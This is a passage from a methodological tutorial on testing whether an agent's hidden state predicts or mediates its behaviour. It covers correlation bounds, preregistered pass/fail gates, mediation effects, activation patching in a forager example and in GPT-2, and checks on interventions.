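Researchers often measure two links and want to infer a third. Suppose a number in the forager's memory, H, has a correlation of 0.8 with Z, a measure of how recently the forager saw the hawk's shadow. In a separate experiment, Z has a correlation of 0.6 with B, how fast the forager heads home. These two correlations limit the correlation between H and B to a range, but they don't fix it at their product, 0.48.

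To find the range, put all three variables on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write a for the correlation of H with Z and b for that of Z with B. Each of H and B then splits into a part that Z predicts and a remainder:

H = aZ + √(1 − a²) U

B = bZ + √(1 − b²) V

Here U and V also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and neither correlates with Z. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

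corr(H,B) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × corr(U,V)

The last factor is the *partial correlation* of H and B given Z, which is the correlation that remains after removing the part of each that Z predicts. It can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation of H with B can lie anywhere from ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, this is 0.48 ± 0.48, or 0 to 0.96, so two fairly strong links are compatible with anything from no overall link to a nearly perfect one. The product, 0.48, is correct only if the partial correlation is zero.

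In the forager, U covers every influence on the number in memory except the shadow, and V covers every influence on the speed of retreat except the shadow. If hunger raises the number but slows the retreat, the partial correlation is negative and the link is weaker than 0.48. If injury raises the number and also speeds up the retreat, the link is stronger than 0.48.

Two positive correlations guarantee a positive link only when a² + b² is greater than 1. Two correlations of 0.7 just miss this, and allow anything from −0.02 to 1. Two of 0.9 allow 0.62 to 1. (When some of the variables are yes-or-no, like success, the possible range can be narrower.)

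*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) proves a product rule for causal effects in chains of yes-or-no variables. The effect of one variable on another is defined as the change in the probability that the later variable is "yes" when someone sets the earlier one to "yes" instead of "no". The average effect of the first variable on the last is the product of the effects at each step. With one intermediate variable, setting the first variable can change the outcome's probability only by changing the intermediate variable's probability. The overall effect is therefore that change times the difference the intermediate variable makes to the outcome's probability. If the effects at the two steps are 0.8 and 0.6, the overall effect is exactly 0.48.

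The rule gives one value instead of a range because it assumes much more. It assumes that each variable affects later ones only through the next in the chain, and that nothing outside the chain influences two of its parts. Dawid and colleagues express the second condition as mutual independence between the starting variable and the factors that determine how each later step responds. The hungry forager example violates this condition because hunger affects both the memory and the retreat.

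These assumptions have a testable consequence. If a researcher already knows the current value in the chain, earlier values should not improve the prediction of the next one. If they do improve it, the assumptions are false, but Dawid and colleagues point out that the assumptions may be false even when there is no improvement.

Even a chain that satisfies every assumption may not explain a particular case. Dawid and colleagues give the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. If Ann took it and is healthy, the probability that the medicine is the reason is between 0.5 and 1. Observing any number of intermediate steps in her case, all with the expected result, might narrow that range only to between 0.58 and 1. A researcher explaining why one episode succeeded would face the same limit.

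If a chain is broken or doubtful, the researcher should ideally measure the hidden state and the behaviour in the same episodes, which makes the inference unnecessary, or report the range where that isn't possible. The range applies only if both links come from the same mix of cases, so it would not apply if the 0.8 came from open arenas and the 0.6 from sheltered ones.

### How the gate works

A researcher who can measure the state and the behaviour together can set up the gate as follows, before fitting any probe to the data that will decide the result:

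1. List the strata, the kinds of case that might differ in both state and behaviour. For a forager these could be arena types or versions of the environment, and for a language agent they could be individual tasks.
2. Fit a baseline that receives only the stratum, and a second model that receives the stratum and the hidden state. Compare them on held-out episodes.
3. Fix the smallest gain that would make the link worth claiming, including the scale on which to measure it.
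4. Calculate the gain separately for each trained agent, and treat each agent as one observation.
5. Fix what will count as a pass, a fail and an inconclusive result.

The stratum baseline supplements the probe baselines for the observation, the history and the agent's output, and the researcher can combine them. Strata are useful only if both the state and the behaviour vary within them. If the state were high in every easy episode and low in every hard one, no analysis could separate it from difficulty. Mehta and Datta had this problem when they tried to predict whether individual runs would be correct. Their agent answered 64 of the 100 questions correctly in all ten runs and 23 incorrectly in all ten, so only 13 questions had both successful and failed runs to compare.

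Whether a link passes can depend on the scale used for the minimum gain. In the ten-point example, difficulty alone predicts success with an ROC-AUC of 0.813, and adding the state raises this only to 0.829. The link would fail a gate that required an ROC-AUC gain of 0.02 but pass one that required a five-point difference in success rates. ROC-AUC gain is suited to ranking episodes by risk, and the difference in success rates is suited to describing how success rates differ between high and low states. But a researcher who chooses between the scales after seeing the results can usually find one on which the link passes.

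If a claim is about agents trained in a certain way, the replicates have to be trained agents. A million episodes from one forager would measure the link in that forager very precisely, but would not show how much the link varies between training seeds. If the claim is about a single agent, episodes can be the replicates, as long as the claim names that agent.

The researcher can judge the link by a 95% confidence interval for the average gain across agents. The link passes if the whole interval lies above the minimum gain and fails if the whole interval lies below it. The result is inconclusive if the interval includes the minimum or if a check on the method fails, for instance if the probe cannot find a feature known to be present.

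### Applying the gate to the two examples

Suppose the minimum gain is five points, where the gain is the difference in success rates at each difficulty level, averaged over the two levels. The researcher trains ten agents, runs 1,000 episodes with each, and finds that the estimated gain has a standard deviation of six points across agents.

If the agents follow the no-link pattern on average, the interval runs from about −4.3 to 4.3 points. The whole interval is below five points, so the link fails even though the pooled gap is 36 points. If the agents follow the ten-point pattern on average, the interval runs from about 5.7 to 14.3 points, and the link passes.

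With only three agents, the interval for the ten-point pattern would run from about −5 to 25, so the result would be inconclusive. If the researcher treated the 3,000 episodes as independent observations, the interval would shrink to about 6 to 14, and the result would appear to pass. That interval would be too narrow because it ignores how much the agents differ from one another.

An average over strata can still pass because of one stratum alone, as the easy questions in Mehta and Datta's study suggest. To support a claim that the link holds at every difficulty, the pass rule should require the minimum gain at every difficulty. A researcher who discovers afterwards that the link holds for easy episodes can report this, but should treat it as a new hypothesis and test it on new agents.

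A pass in the ten-point example supports the claim that, among agents trained in this way and in episodes of the same difficulty, the success rate is about ten points higher when the state is high. This claim is only predictive. Because the researcher never changed the state, even a stricter minimum gain would not show that the state contributes to success.

### When adjusting does harm

Adding a variable to the baseline can remove a real link if the state affects that variable. Suppose the forager takes a safe route home in 90% of episodes when its state is high and 10% when its state is low. Whatever its state, it survives 80% of the time on the safe route and 40% on the other. It therefore survives in 76% of high-state episodes and 44% of low-state ones, but a baseline that includes the route would remove this difference.

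Dismissing the link here would be a mistake, even though these figures have the same pattern as the no-link example. Difficulty is settled before the episode starts, so the state cannot change it, but the forager chooses its route after the researcher records the state, perhaps because of that state. A baseline that includes the route also uses information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction.

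Adjusting can also create a link where there was none. Suppose the forager's state is high half the time, the hawk is far away half the time, and the two are unrelated. The forager succeeds in 90% of episodes with a distant hawk and 30% with a near one, so its success rate is 60% whether its state is high or low. Suppose also that an episode runs long if the state is high or the hawk is far away. If the researcher looks only at long episodes, every one with a low state has a distant hawk, so the forager succeeds in 90% of them. Every high-state episode is long, so the success rate for those stays at 60%. Selecting episodes by length has created a 30-point gap between the two states.

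The strata should therefore be defined by variables fixed before the researcher records the hidden state. This rule is harder to apply when the agent has already been acting for some time. In Mehta and Datta's study, the similarity of the text that the runs had retrieved predicted their consistency better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After controlling for the full text, the partial correlation between hidden states and consistency was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. Mehta and Datta think that similar inputs produce both similar states and similar behaviour.

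Controlling for retrieved text is fair if the agent retrieved it before the fourth step, when the hidden states were recorded, because that text helped to produce them. Text retrieved later could partly result from the state, so controlling for it could hide a real link. Earlier hidden states also influenced what the agent searched for, so controlling for the earlier text only tests whether the state at the fourth step adds anything to what the agent has already read. It doesn't test whether hidden states mattered earlier in the run.

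### Fixing the rule in advance

A gate guards against favourable choices only if the researcher fixes it first. *Preregistration* lets others check this by putting the hypotheses and decision rules in a dated public record before the results exist. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with incomplete observations, committed its predictions to version control before submitting each batch of runs. It also fixed the constants, the verdict for each outcome, and the checks that had to pass before anyone read a verdict. Its rules apply to each training seed. For example, a seed counted as keeping a good solution only if its final cost was between 0.20 and 0.27 and its gain was at most 5.

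Sometimes a control shows that a planned test cannot answer its question. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) examined whether rewarding an agent for exploring would improve the task information in its memory, and registered six predictions about probes before fitting any. One prediction concerned an environment where an untrained network's state already revealed the relevant cue with a score of 0.94 to 1.00. Training had almost no room to improve on that score, so the paper called the prediction untestable. The result is inconclusive, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

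Keeping to a registered rule can mean giving up an experiment. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) planned an intervention that could go ahead only if a preliminary check succeeded. The check failed in all six combinations of model family and time horizon. If only the first horizon had counted, part of the experiment could have gone ahead with two model families. The paper rejected that option because it would have meant choosing the horizon after seeing which one gave the needed answer.

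Researchers can also preregister part of a study. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to replicate a repair to an agent system, already knowing that the repair worked. They acknowledge that they could not claim to have predicted the direction of the effect. They preregistered the replication procedure, the seeds and the checks that they were testing the right versions of the system. They also list the runs they threw out, including five that they replaced because they were unsure which model had produced them. Readers need such a list to tell whether researchers discarded inconvenient runs.

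### The sixty-society study

Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, gives an unusually detailed account of a set of gates and what happened to them. A "society" here is a chain of four calls to the same small language model, which pass learned vectors, called packets, from one call to the next. The society receives a starting number and must apply up to three arithmetic operations to it in order. Marincat wanted to know whether a society learns to handle new combinations of operations better if each call can read only its own part of the instructions, a restriction called masking. ("Composition" in this study means combining operations and has nothing to do with the mix of cases.)

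Marincat trained 60 societies, one for each combination of five conditions, six random initialisations and two orderings of the training data. Each masked society was therefore paired with one that had the same initialisation and training examples but could read everything, which gave 12 matched pairs for each comparison.

For masking to pass, all of the following had to hold:

- In at least 11 of the 12 pairs, the masked society was more accurate by at least 0.20, on new combinations of two operations and also on new combinations of three.
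- The median advantage was at least 0.25 for both.
- The masked societies had a median accuracy of at least 0.70 on three operations, and none fell below 0.40 on either kind.
- In at least 11 masked societies, cutting off all the packets reduced accuracy to 0.11 or less, where guessing would give about 0.06.

Marincat's pass rule is so exact because of an earlier study. That study found a large advantage for masking but failed its own pass rule, because a median accuracy was 0.6988 and the rule required 0.70. Marincat still counts that study as a formal failure and reports the new one separately.

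This time masking passed easily. With labels marking each call's own instructions, all 12 pairs cleared the margins, with median advantages of 0.846 for two operations and 0.859 for three. The comparison without labels also passed. Each society answered 15,708 test questions on three operations, but Marincat did not count these as replicates. The 12 pairs are not fully independent either, because they come from six initialisations, so a supplementary test used the initialisations as its units. With only six, the smallest possible p-value was 1/32, or about 0.031, so the main evidence for masking is the size and consistency of the advantage. All the societies also learned the same set of operations, so the result may not extend to other tasks.

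Other gates did not pass. The labels were meant to test whether masking helps merely by showing each call which instructions are its own. If it does, labels might also help societies that could read everything. Before drawing a conclusion, Marincat required evidence that at least 11 of the 12 labelled societies without masking used the labels, and none did. The comparison meant to show an improvement from the labels also failed, but because the societies had not used them, this could not show whether usable labels would have helped. Marincat calls the question "unresolved rather than refuted".

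The inconclusive results came from a condition that replaced the other calls' instructions with irrelevant text of the same length. This condition was meant to test whether masking works by hiding those instructions or by giving each call less text. Seven of its 12 societies learned to handle new combinations well, four barely learned the training task, and one managed two operations but not three. The results did not pass the gates for a difference in either direction. Marincat had also registered gates for *no* important difference, but these required the societies being compared to be competent, and too many were not.

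Marincat reports the comparison as inconclusive. If pass and fail had been the only possible verdicts, a reader could easily have taken the failures as evidence that the irrelevant text made no difference. Throughout, Marincat uses "fail" to mean that a criterion was not met, which does not show that there was no effect. A fail under the gate described above is stronger, because the whole interval has to lie below the minimum gain.

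Marincat also departed from the plan by running 59 of the 60 final evaluations before all 60 societies had finished training. Marincat had seen summaries of the results before correcting an error in the registered paperwork, which listed 1,224 test cases for one diagnostic instead of 2,448. Some records of the checks on the rented computers no longer exist. These lapses weaken the protection of preregistration, but they probably do not explain the main result, because the test questions and scoring code were already fixed. The smallest advantages in any pair were also well above the required 0.20, at 0.71 for two operations and 0.39 for three.

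Marincat's main gate could support a causal claim about masking because masking was an experimental treatment applied to one society in each pair. Claims about the packets required separate tests. In 18 masked societies, Marincat replaced packets with others that should lead to a different answer. These tests included only questions the societies had originally answered correctly, and the societies gave the predicted answer in every eligible case. Marincat concludes that the packets affect the answers in those cases, but that this does not establish mediation, because the packets' content might not be why masked societies handle new combinations better.

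## Testing whether the hidden state mediates behaviour

The hawk's shadow appears in the current observation and also changes the hidden state. The policy takes both as input, so the shadow can affect the forager's decision by two routes. A mediation test measures how much of the shadow's effect on retreat goes through the hidden state, or through one part of it the researcher has chosen.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

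Let X be 1 when the shadow is overhead and 0 when it isn't. Let M be a number in the forager's memory, and let Y be 1 if the forager retreats and 0 if it stays. M(x) is the value M takes when the researcher sets X to x. Y(x, m) is the value Y takes when the researcher sets X to x and M to m. Both refer to the same moment of the same episode, with the same random numbers. If the researcher doesn't set M, the forager's behaviour is Y(1, M(1)) with a shadow and Y(0, M(0)) without one.

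With E standing for an average over situations, the definitions are:

- Total effect: E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. The shadow appears, and M responds as it normally would.
- Controlled direct effect: E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]. The shadow appears while the researcher holds M at a chosen value m.
- Natural direct effect: E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. The shadow appears, but M keeps the value it would have had without it.
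- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. There is no shadow, but M takes the value that a shadow would have given it.

These ideas come from medical statistics. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the usual way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer. The paper also introduced what is now called the natural direct effect, naming it the "pure direct effect".

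Indirect effects were harder to define. Holding the mediator fixed isolates the direct effect, but no variable can be held fixed to isolate the indirect one. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) got around this by giving different parts of the system different inputs. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease. The drug's indirect effect is the change in recovery if no patient received the drug but each took as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug.

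The natural and controlled direct effects can disagree. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because this patient would take no aspirin without the drug. If a doctor fixes the patient's aspirin at a normal dose, the controlled direct effect is positive.

### One decision by the forager

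Suppose M can only be high or low. It is high in 90% of situations with a shadow and 20% of those without. The forager's probability of retreating depends on both the shadow and M:

| | M high | M low |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| No shadow | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If nothing else influences both M and retreat, we can calculate all the effects from these numbers. The forager retreats with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 when there is a shadow, and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28 when there isn't. The total effect is therefore 0.48.

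For the direct effect, the shadow appears but M is high only 20% of the time, as it would be without the shadow. The forager then retreats with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is 0.20 above the baseline of 0.28. For the indirect effect, there is no shadow but M is high 90% of the time. The probability of retreat is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is 0.28 above the baseline. So M accounts for 0.28 of the total effect of 0.48, or a little under 60%.

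A second forager has a policy that ignores M. Like the first, it retreats with probability 0.76 when there is a shadow and 0.28 when there isn't, and its M responds to the shadow in the same way. If the shadow is present half the time, the second forager retreats 67% of the time when M is high and 33% of the time when M is low. A probe on M would therefore predict its behaviour fairly well, even though the indirect effect through M is zero.

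The gap is wider for the first forager, at 76% and 22%, but a researcher studying only one agent can't make that comparison. Comparing situations with the same cue works better. When there is a shadow, the first forager retreats 80% of the time if M is high and 40% if M is low, while the second retreats 76% of the time either way.

Even this comparison can mislead. A third forager's policy might read another number, N, which the network also copies into M. Recordings of the shadow, M and retreat would match those from the first forager, so the calculation above would again give an indirect effect of 0.28. But overwriting M would not change the third forager's behaviour, because its policy reads N.

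### Measuring the effects by patching

In a simulated agent, a researcher can measure these effects by activation patching, which means replacing a hidden state with the one from another run. For the forager, the procedure is:

1. Save the simulation just before the shadow would appear, including the forager's memory and the state of the random number generator.
2. Run the next step once with the shadow and once without it, changing nothing else. Record M and the probability of retreat in both runs. The difference between the two probabilities is the total effect.
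3. Run the step without the shadow again, but overwrite M with its value from the shadow run before the policy reads it. The increase over the ordinary no-shadow run is the indirect effect.
4. Run the step with the shadow again, but overwrite M with its value from the no-shadow run. The increase over the ordinary no-shadow run is the direct effect. The decrease from the ordinary shadow run is the part of the total effect that disappears when M does not respond to the shadow.
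5. Repeat this from many saved moments and average the differences.

Recording the policy's probability of retreating is better than recording the action it chooses, because the choice adds random noise. In pairs of runs where the shadow switches the first forager's M from low to high, the probability of retreating is 0.2 in the ordinary no-shadow run and 0.8 in the ordinary shadow run. Switching M to high in the no-shadow run raises the probability by 0.4, to 0.6, and switching M to low in the shadow run lowers it by 0.4, to 0.4. If the shadow never lowers M, it raises M in 70% of pairs and leaves it unchanged in the rest, so the average indirect effect is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, as before.

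An average effect near zero doesn't prove that M carries none of the effect, since M might make retreat more likely in open arenas and less likely in sheltered ones. The researcher should therefore also look at the effects within each kind of case. The pass rule for predictive links applies here too, with a minimum indirect effect in place of a minimum gain in prediction and with trained agents as the replicates.

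The runs in a pair have to start from the same saved moment. To see why, suppose the forager makes half of its choices far from the burrow and half near it. Far from the burrow, the shadow switches M from low to high, but M doesn't affect the forager's choices. Near the burrow, M is always low, although the forager would retreat with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2 if M were high. M carries none of the shadow's effect in either place, and matched pairs would show this.

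If the researcher instead took each replacement value from a randomly chosen shadow run, half of the no-shadow runs near the burrow would receive a high value. The average probability of retreat near the burrow would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the researcher would find an average indirect effect of 0.15 over both places where none exists. Taking each replacement from a shadow run at the same distance from the burrow would avoid the error in this case.

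*Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses "interventional" effects, where each patient's mediator takes a value drawn at random from similar patients. Researchers can estimate these effects in some studies where they can't estimate the natural effects. Researchers who can rerun an agent rarely need this substitute.

The term "indirect effect" is used more loosely in research on language models. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues define it as the difference made by changing a component from its natural value to another value. That value may come from a different input, or it may be zero, an average or the original value with noise added. They warn that these are different operations and pick out different components.

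To show that the shadow's effect on retreat passes through M, an experimenter has to replace M's value with the one the shadow produces. Setting M to zero tests only whether M matters to retreat. Papers also differ in the order of subtraction. The formula in Mueller and colleagues' survey subtracts the patched result from the ordinary one, the reverse of Pearl's, so a negative number there can mean that the patch increased the outcome.

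### The first use on language models

Researchers altered activations before anyone applied mediation analysis to language models. An earlier version of the survey (2024) mentions a 2018 study that used a probe to work out how to change a network's activations. It credits the wider popularity of causal methods to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which studied gender bias in GPT-2 and several other models.

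One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a 3.1% probability of being the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find the indirect effect of a neuron, they ran the nurse sentence with that neuron set to its value from the man sentence. To find the direct effect, they ran the man sentence with the neuron held at its value from the nurse sentence.

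They also studied attention heads, which move information between words, using sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two people. The intervention swapped the pronoun. In the small version of GPT-2, patching ten heads had as large an effect as patching all 144, and the first six of the ten were in two neighbouring layers. An untrained copy of the model did not show this concentration, so the concentration comes from training rather than the network's design.

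The results for neurons are less informative. The largest indirect effects were in the word embedding, the network's initial list of numbers for each word, and in the first layer after it. Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the position of the profession, so replacing the whole embedding there would be equivalent to changing "nurse" to "man" in the prompt, and a large effect is close to guaranteed. The more informative finding is that patching a small fraction of the neurons was enough to reproduce the effect of patching all of them.

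### When the cue and the state interact

The first forager's direct and indirect effects add up to the total because a high M raises the probability of retreat by 0.4 whether or not there is a shadow. In other agents the effect of M depends on the cue, which statisticians call an interaction.

One hypothetical forager retreats with probability 0.9 if there is a shadow and M is high, and 0.1 otherwise. Another retreats with probability 0.9 if there is a shadow or M is high, and 0.1 if neither is true. In both, M responds to the shadow as before.

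| Forager | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect (M from shadow run put into no-shadow run) | Effect lost (M from no-shadow run put into shadow run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Ignores M | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs both shadow and high M | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Needs either shadow or high M | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0 |

When the forager needs both, a researcher who patched only the no-shadow runs would find an indirect effect of zero and might conclude that M plays no part. Patching the shadow runs would show that most of the shadow's effect depends on M having responded. When either is enough, the two patches give the opposite pattern, and the direct and indirect effects add up to 1.20, almost twice the total effect.

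Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect plus the amount lost by undoing M's response. In the table, 0.16 + 0.56 = 0.72 and 0.64 + 0 = 0.64. The two versions of the indirect effect are equal in linear systems, so the distinction is easy to miss. In a neural network, the researcher should patch in both directions and report both results.

The two directions correspond roughly to two kinds of evidence on Jones and Kording's list. Putting the shadow's value of M into a no-shadow run tests whether M is sufficient to produce retreat, and undoing M's response in a shadow run tests whether that response is necessary. M passes only the test of necessity in the forager that needs both, and only the test of sufficiency in the forager that needs either.

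*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a medical example of the same problem. A drug activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the active proteins can affect the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, proposed splitting the total effect into four parts to make the interaction visible. With "low" as the reference value of M, the formulas in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* give the following results for the forager that needs both:

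- The controlled direct effect, with M held low, is 0.
- The pure indirect effect, which is the natural indirect effect defined above, is 0.
- The reference interaction is 0.16. It arises because M is high 20% of the time even without a shadow, and in those situations the shadow raises the probability of retreat by 0.8.
- The mediated interaction is 0.56. The shadow makes M high in an additional 70% of situations, and that lets the shadow itself have an effect of 0.8.

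Whether the mediated interaction counts as mediation is partly a matter of definition. It requires the shadow to change M, but that change would have no effect without the shadow in view. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that researchers often treat it as a statistical nuisance when they could learn something useful from it. For the forager, writing "retreat depends on the shadow's effect on M, but only while the shadow is in view" would be clearer than giving a single percentage mediated.

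Whether the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect also depends on the scale. In a pair of runs where the shadow switches the original forager's M from low to high, the probability of retreat rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The direct effect of 0.2 and the indirect effect of 0.4 add up to the total of 0.6. The same forager's effects don't add up on a proportional scale like the one Vig and colleagues used, with the odds of retreat in place of their ratio. On that scale, the direct effect is 1.67 and the indirect effect is 5, but the total is 15.

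Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, given how non-linear the models are. The separate effects of the attention heads also added up to within about 11% of the effect of patching all the heads together. These findings are about gender bias in those models and don't justify assuming that effects will add up elsewhere.

### Assumptions about patients and about networks

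Researchers who study patients cannot observe Y(1, M(0)), so they have to infer it from other patients. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* lists the assumptions that this normally requires. For the forager they translate as follows:

| Assumption | In a study of patients | In a network that can be rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unmeasured influences both the cue and M, or both the cue and behaviour | Randomising the treatment takes care of this | The researcher sets the cue |
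| Nothing unmeasured influences both M and behaviour | Randomising the treatment does not help | The researcher sets M |
| Nothing that the cue changes goes on to influence both M and behaviour | Randomising the treatment does not help | The researcher sets M and leaves the rest as the chosen cue made it |
| Every value of the cue can occur with every value of M | There must be some chance of each combination | The researcher can create the combination, even if it never occurs normally |
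| The observed outcome is the one that would follow from setting the cue and M to their observed values | Researchers have to assume this | This holds if the patch reproduces the values exactly |

The third forager violates the assumption that nothing the cue changes influences both M and retreat. The shadow alters N, which influences both. Recording N as well would not satisfy the assumption, which rules out both measured and unmeasured influences of this kind. Overwriting M shows directly whether M affects retreat.

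Robins and Greenland showed that even a trial that observes each person both with and without the exposure can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Such a trial measures M(1), M(0) and the two ordinary outcomes, but not the outcome under exposure with the mediator held at its unexposed value. One assumption they proposed, which *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* states formally, is that each individual's direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator. This assumption fails badly for the forager that needs both, because the shadow's direct effect is 0.8 when M is high and zero when M is low.

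Pearl's method for estimating the effects from ordinary data relies on a different assumption, that outcomes that could never occur together are independent. Critics object that no experiment can check this. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, constructed a case where Pearl's model gives the wrong direct effect even though it correctly predicts the result of every possible experiment on the treatment, the mediator and the outcome.

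Most of this dispute doesn't arise for a simulated agent because, as Vig and colleagues point out, a researcher can obtain a model's output for the same input under any intervention.

Jones and Kording, writing about neurons, show what can go wrong without such interventions. When recorded brain activity is the only route from stimulus to behaviour, their formula for its effect on behaviour is the covariance of stimulus and behaviour divided by the covariance of stimulus and activity. In the forager, the shadow raises the probability of retreat by 0.48 and the probability that M is high by 0.7. The formula therefore gives 0.48/0.7, or about 0.69, as the increase in the probability of retreat from switching M from low to high.

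The true figure is 0.4 for the original forager and zero for the one that ignores M. The formula gives 0.69 for both because it attributes the direct route to M. With a network, the researcher can measure that route in the same experiment.

Several assumptions remain even when a network can be rerun. Removing the shadow must not change anything else in the observation, such as the overall brightness, or the total effect will include the effect of that change. The saved moments must represent the situations the claim is about. A patched run can also put the network in a combination of states that never occurred in training, and its response may then be weak evidence of how it normally works. The procedure above measures the probability of one action. It doesn't track what happens after a different action changes what the forager sees next.

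### Replacing a message between two agents

A reinforcement-learning experiment from September 2026 shows that a replacement can have a strong effect, but that the effect depends heavily on what is replaced. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained two networks, a sender and a receiver, to play a game. The sender saw a private label and sent a message made of learned symbols, and the receiver had to act on the message alone. They earned a reward only when the receiver identified the label correctly.

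In six independent runs of 100,000 decisions each, the receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled message and 50.0% with no message. Liu then replaced the message while holding the receiver's state and the rest of the task fixed. This changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average, and every run's average was between 0.9969 and 0.9997.

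Liu describes the replacement as a shuffled message. With two equally common answers, a shuffled message would still indicate the original answer about half the time, which is why accuracy fell only to 50%. An average shift of 0.998 requires nearly all the replacements to indicate the other answer, so this figure presumably describes a switch between messages with opposite meanings for the receiver.

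Liu documents several failures that preceded the result. In the original game, one pair of actions was best whatever the label, so communicating gave the networks no advantage. Another version let continuous values bypass the discrete symbols, which were the supposed mediator, and a researcher who didn't notice could have attributed the effect of those values to the symbols. Even the final design appeared to fail at first, with accuracy at 50% and a shift of only 0.0009, but the networks had received just 79 training updates. A run with 12,500 succeeded. The early result correctly described those barely trained networks, but it didn't show that the game couldn't produce communication.

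The causal chain in the game runs from the label to the message, from the message to the receiver's internal values, and from those values to the action. Liu's replacement of the message clearly shows that the message affects the action. It doesn't show whether the label affects the message, because Liu didn't change the label. The receiver's accuracy shows that it does, since a receiver using only the message could not be right 99.9% of the time unless the message depended on the label.

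We can therefore say that the message mediates the label's effect on the action. But the game was designed to leave no other route, so if the design worked, all of the effect had to pass through the message. The informative findings are that the networks learned to use the channel at all and that the receiver depended on it almost completely.

Liu did not replace any of the receiver's hidden values, so the experiment provides no evidence about which of them carry the message's effect. Liu says the state was fixed "to the extent implemented by the environment", which may or may not include the receiver's memory. If the memory was fixed, the 0.998 is a controlled direct effect. The equivalent for the forager would be to change the shadow while holding M fixed, which gives the direct effect of 0.20 and leaves the 0.28 that goes through M unmeasured. If the receiver's memory was free to change,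 the 0.998 is the message's total effect, and the experiment doesn't show how that effect divides between routes.

Marincat's packet replacements have a similar limit, since they also changed what one call passed to the next, not the values inside a call. To test a hidden state in Liu's receiver, a researcher would give it the message for the first label and replace some of its internal values with those from a run with the message for the second. If the action switched, those values would be sufficient to carry the message's effect in that situation. The researcher would then give the receiver the second message and replace the same values with those from a run with the first, to see whether the second message's effect disappears.

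## Checking the intervention itself

When a researcher replaces part of an agent's hidden state and the action changes, this shows that the part helps to produce the action only if the edit did just what the researcher intended. An edit can also push the network into states it never normally reaches, damage unrelated computation, or activate a normally unused pathway that affects behaviour. Each of these can produce an effect that the hidden state does not have in ordinary runs. Other parts of the network can also compensate for the edit and hide a real effect.

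### States the agent never reaches

Training shapes how a network responds to the states that occur during training, but does little to constrain its response to others. Suppose the number that records the hawk's shadow stays between 0 and 5 in every recorded episode. If a researcher sets it to 50, the forager may retreat, freeze or run in circles, but none of these would show how the number affects the forager's behaviour when it is 3.

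Replacing latent thoughts with exact zeros made the performance of Kshirsagar's chess model collapse, but replacing them with random noise did not. The model never otherwise receives a zero vector in place of a latent thought, so the collapse probably reflects an unfamiliar input rather than the loss of useful content.

Taking the replacement from a real run reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a value can be normal on its own and abnormal in combination with the rest of the state. The researcher can measure the distance from the whole edited state to the nearest recorded one, and compare it with the usual distance between recorded states. Trying several replacements also helps. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied a network that describes each frame of an Atari game with 16 tokens, and replaced each token with zeros, an average or a random alternative.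 All three methods ranked the tokens' importance in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between zeros and averages and over 0.99 between zeros and random alternatives. One odd replacement value therefore can't explain the ranking, although all three could still be unnatural.

### Damage to unrelated computation

A number in the forager's memory may serve several purposes. If M helps the forager remember where the burrow is as well as whether it saw a shadow, overwriting M could reduce retreats because the forager gets lost. To check for this, the researcher can measure abilities that the edit should not affect, such as finding food and walking around obstacles.

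The researcher should also predict which action will change, and in which direction. General damage is less likely to produce a specific predicted change, but it can if the damaged agent falls back on a default action. For example, a forager that stays put whenever its computation breaks down would seem to have stopped responding to the shadow. Reversing the edit would reveal the mistake, because the forager should then retreat more often, whereas a damaged one would still stay put.

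### Dormant routes

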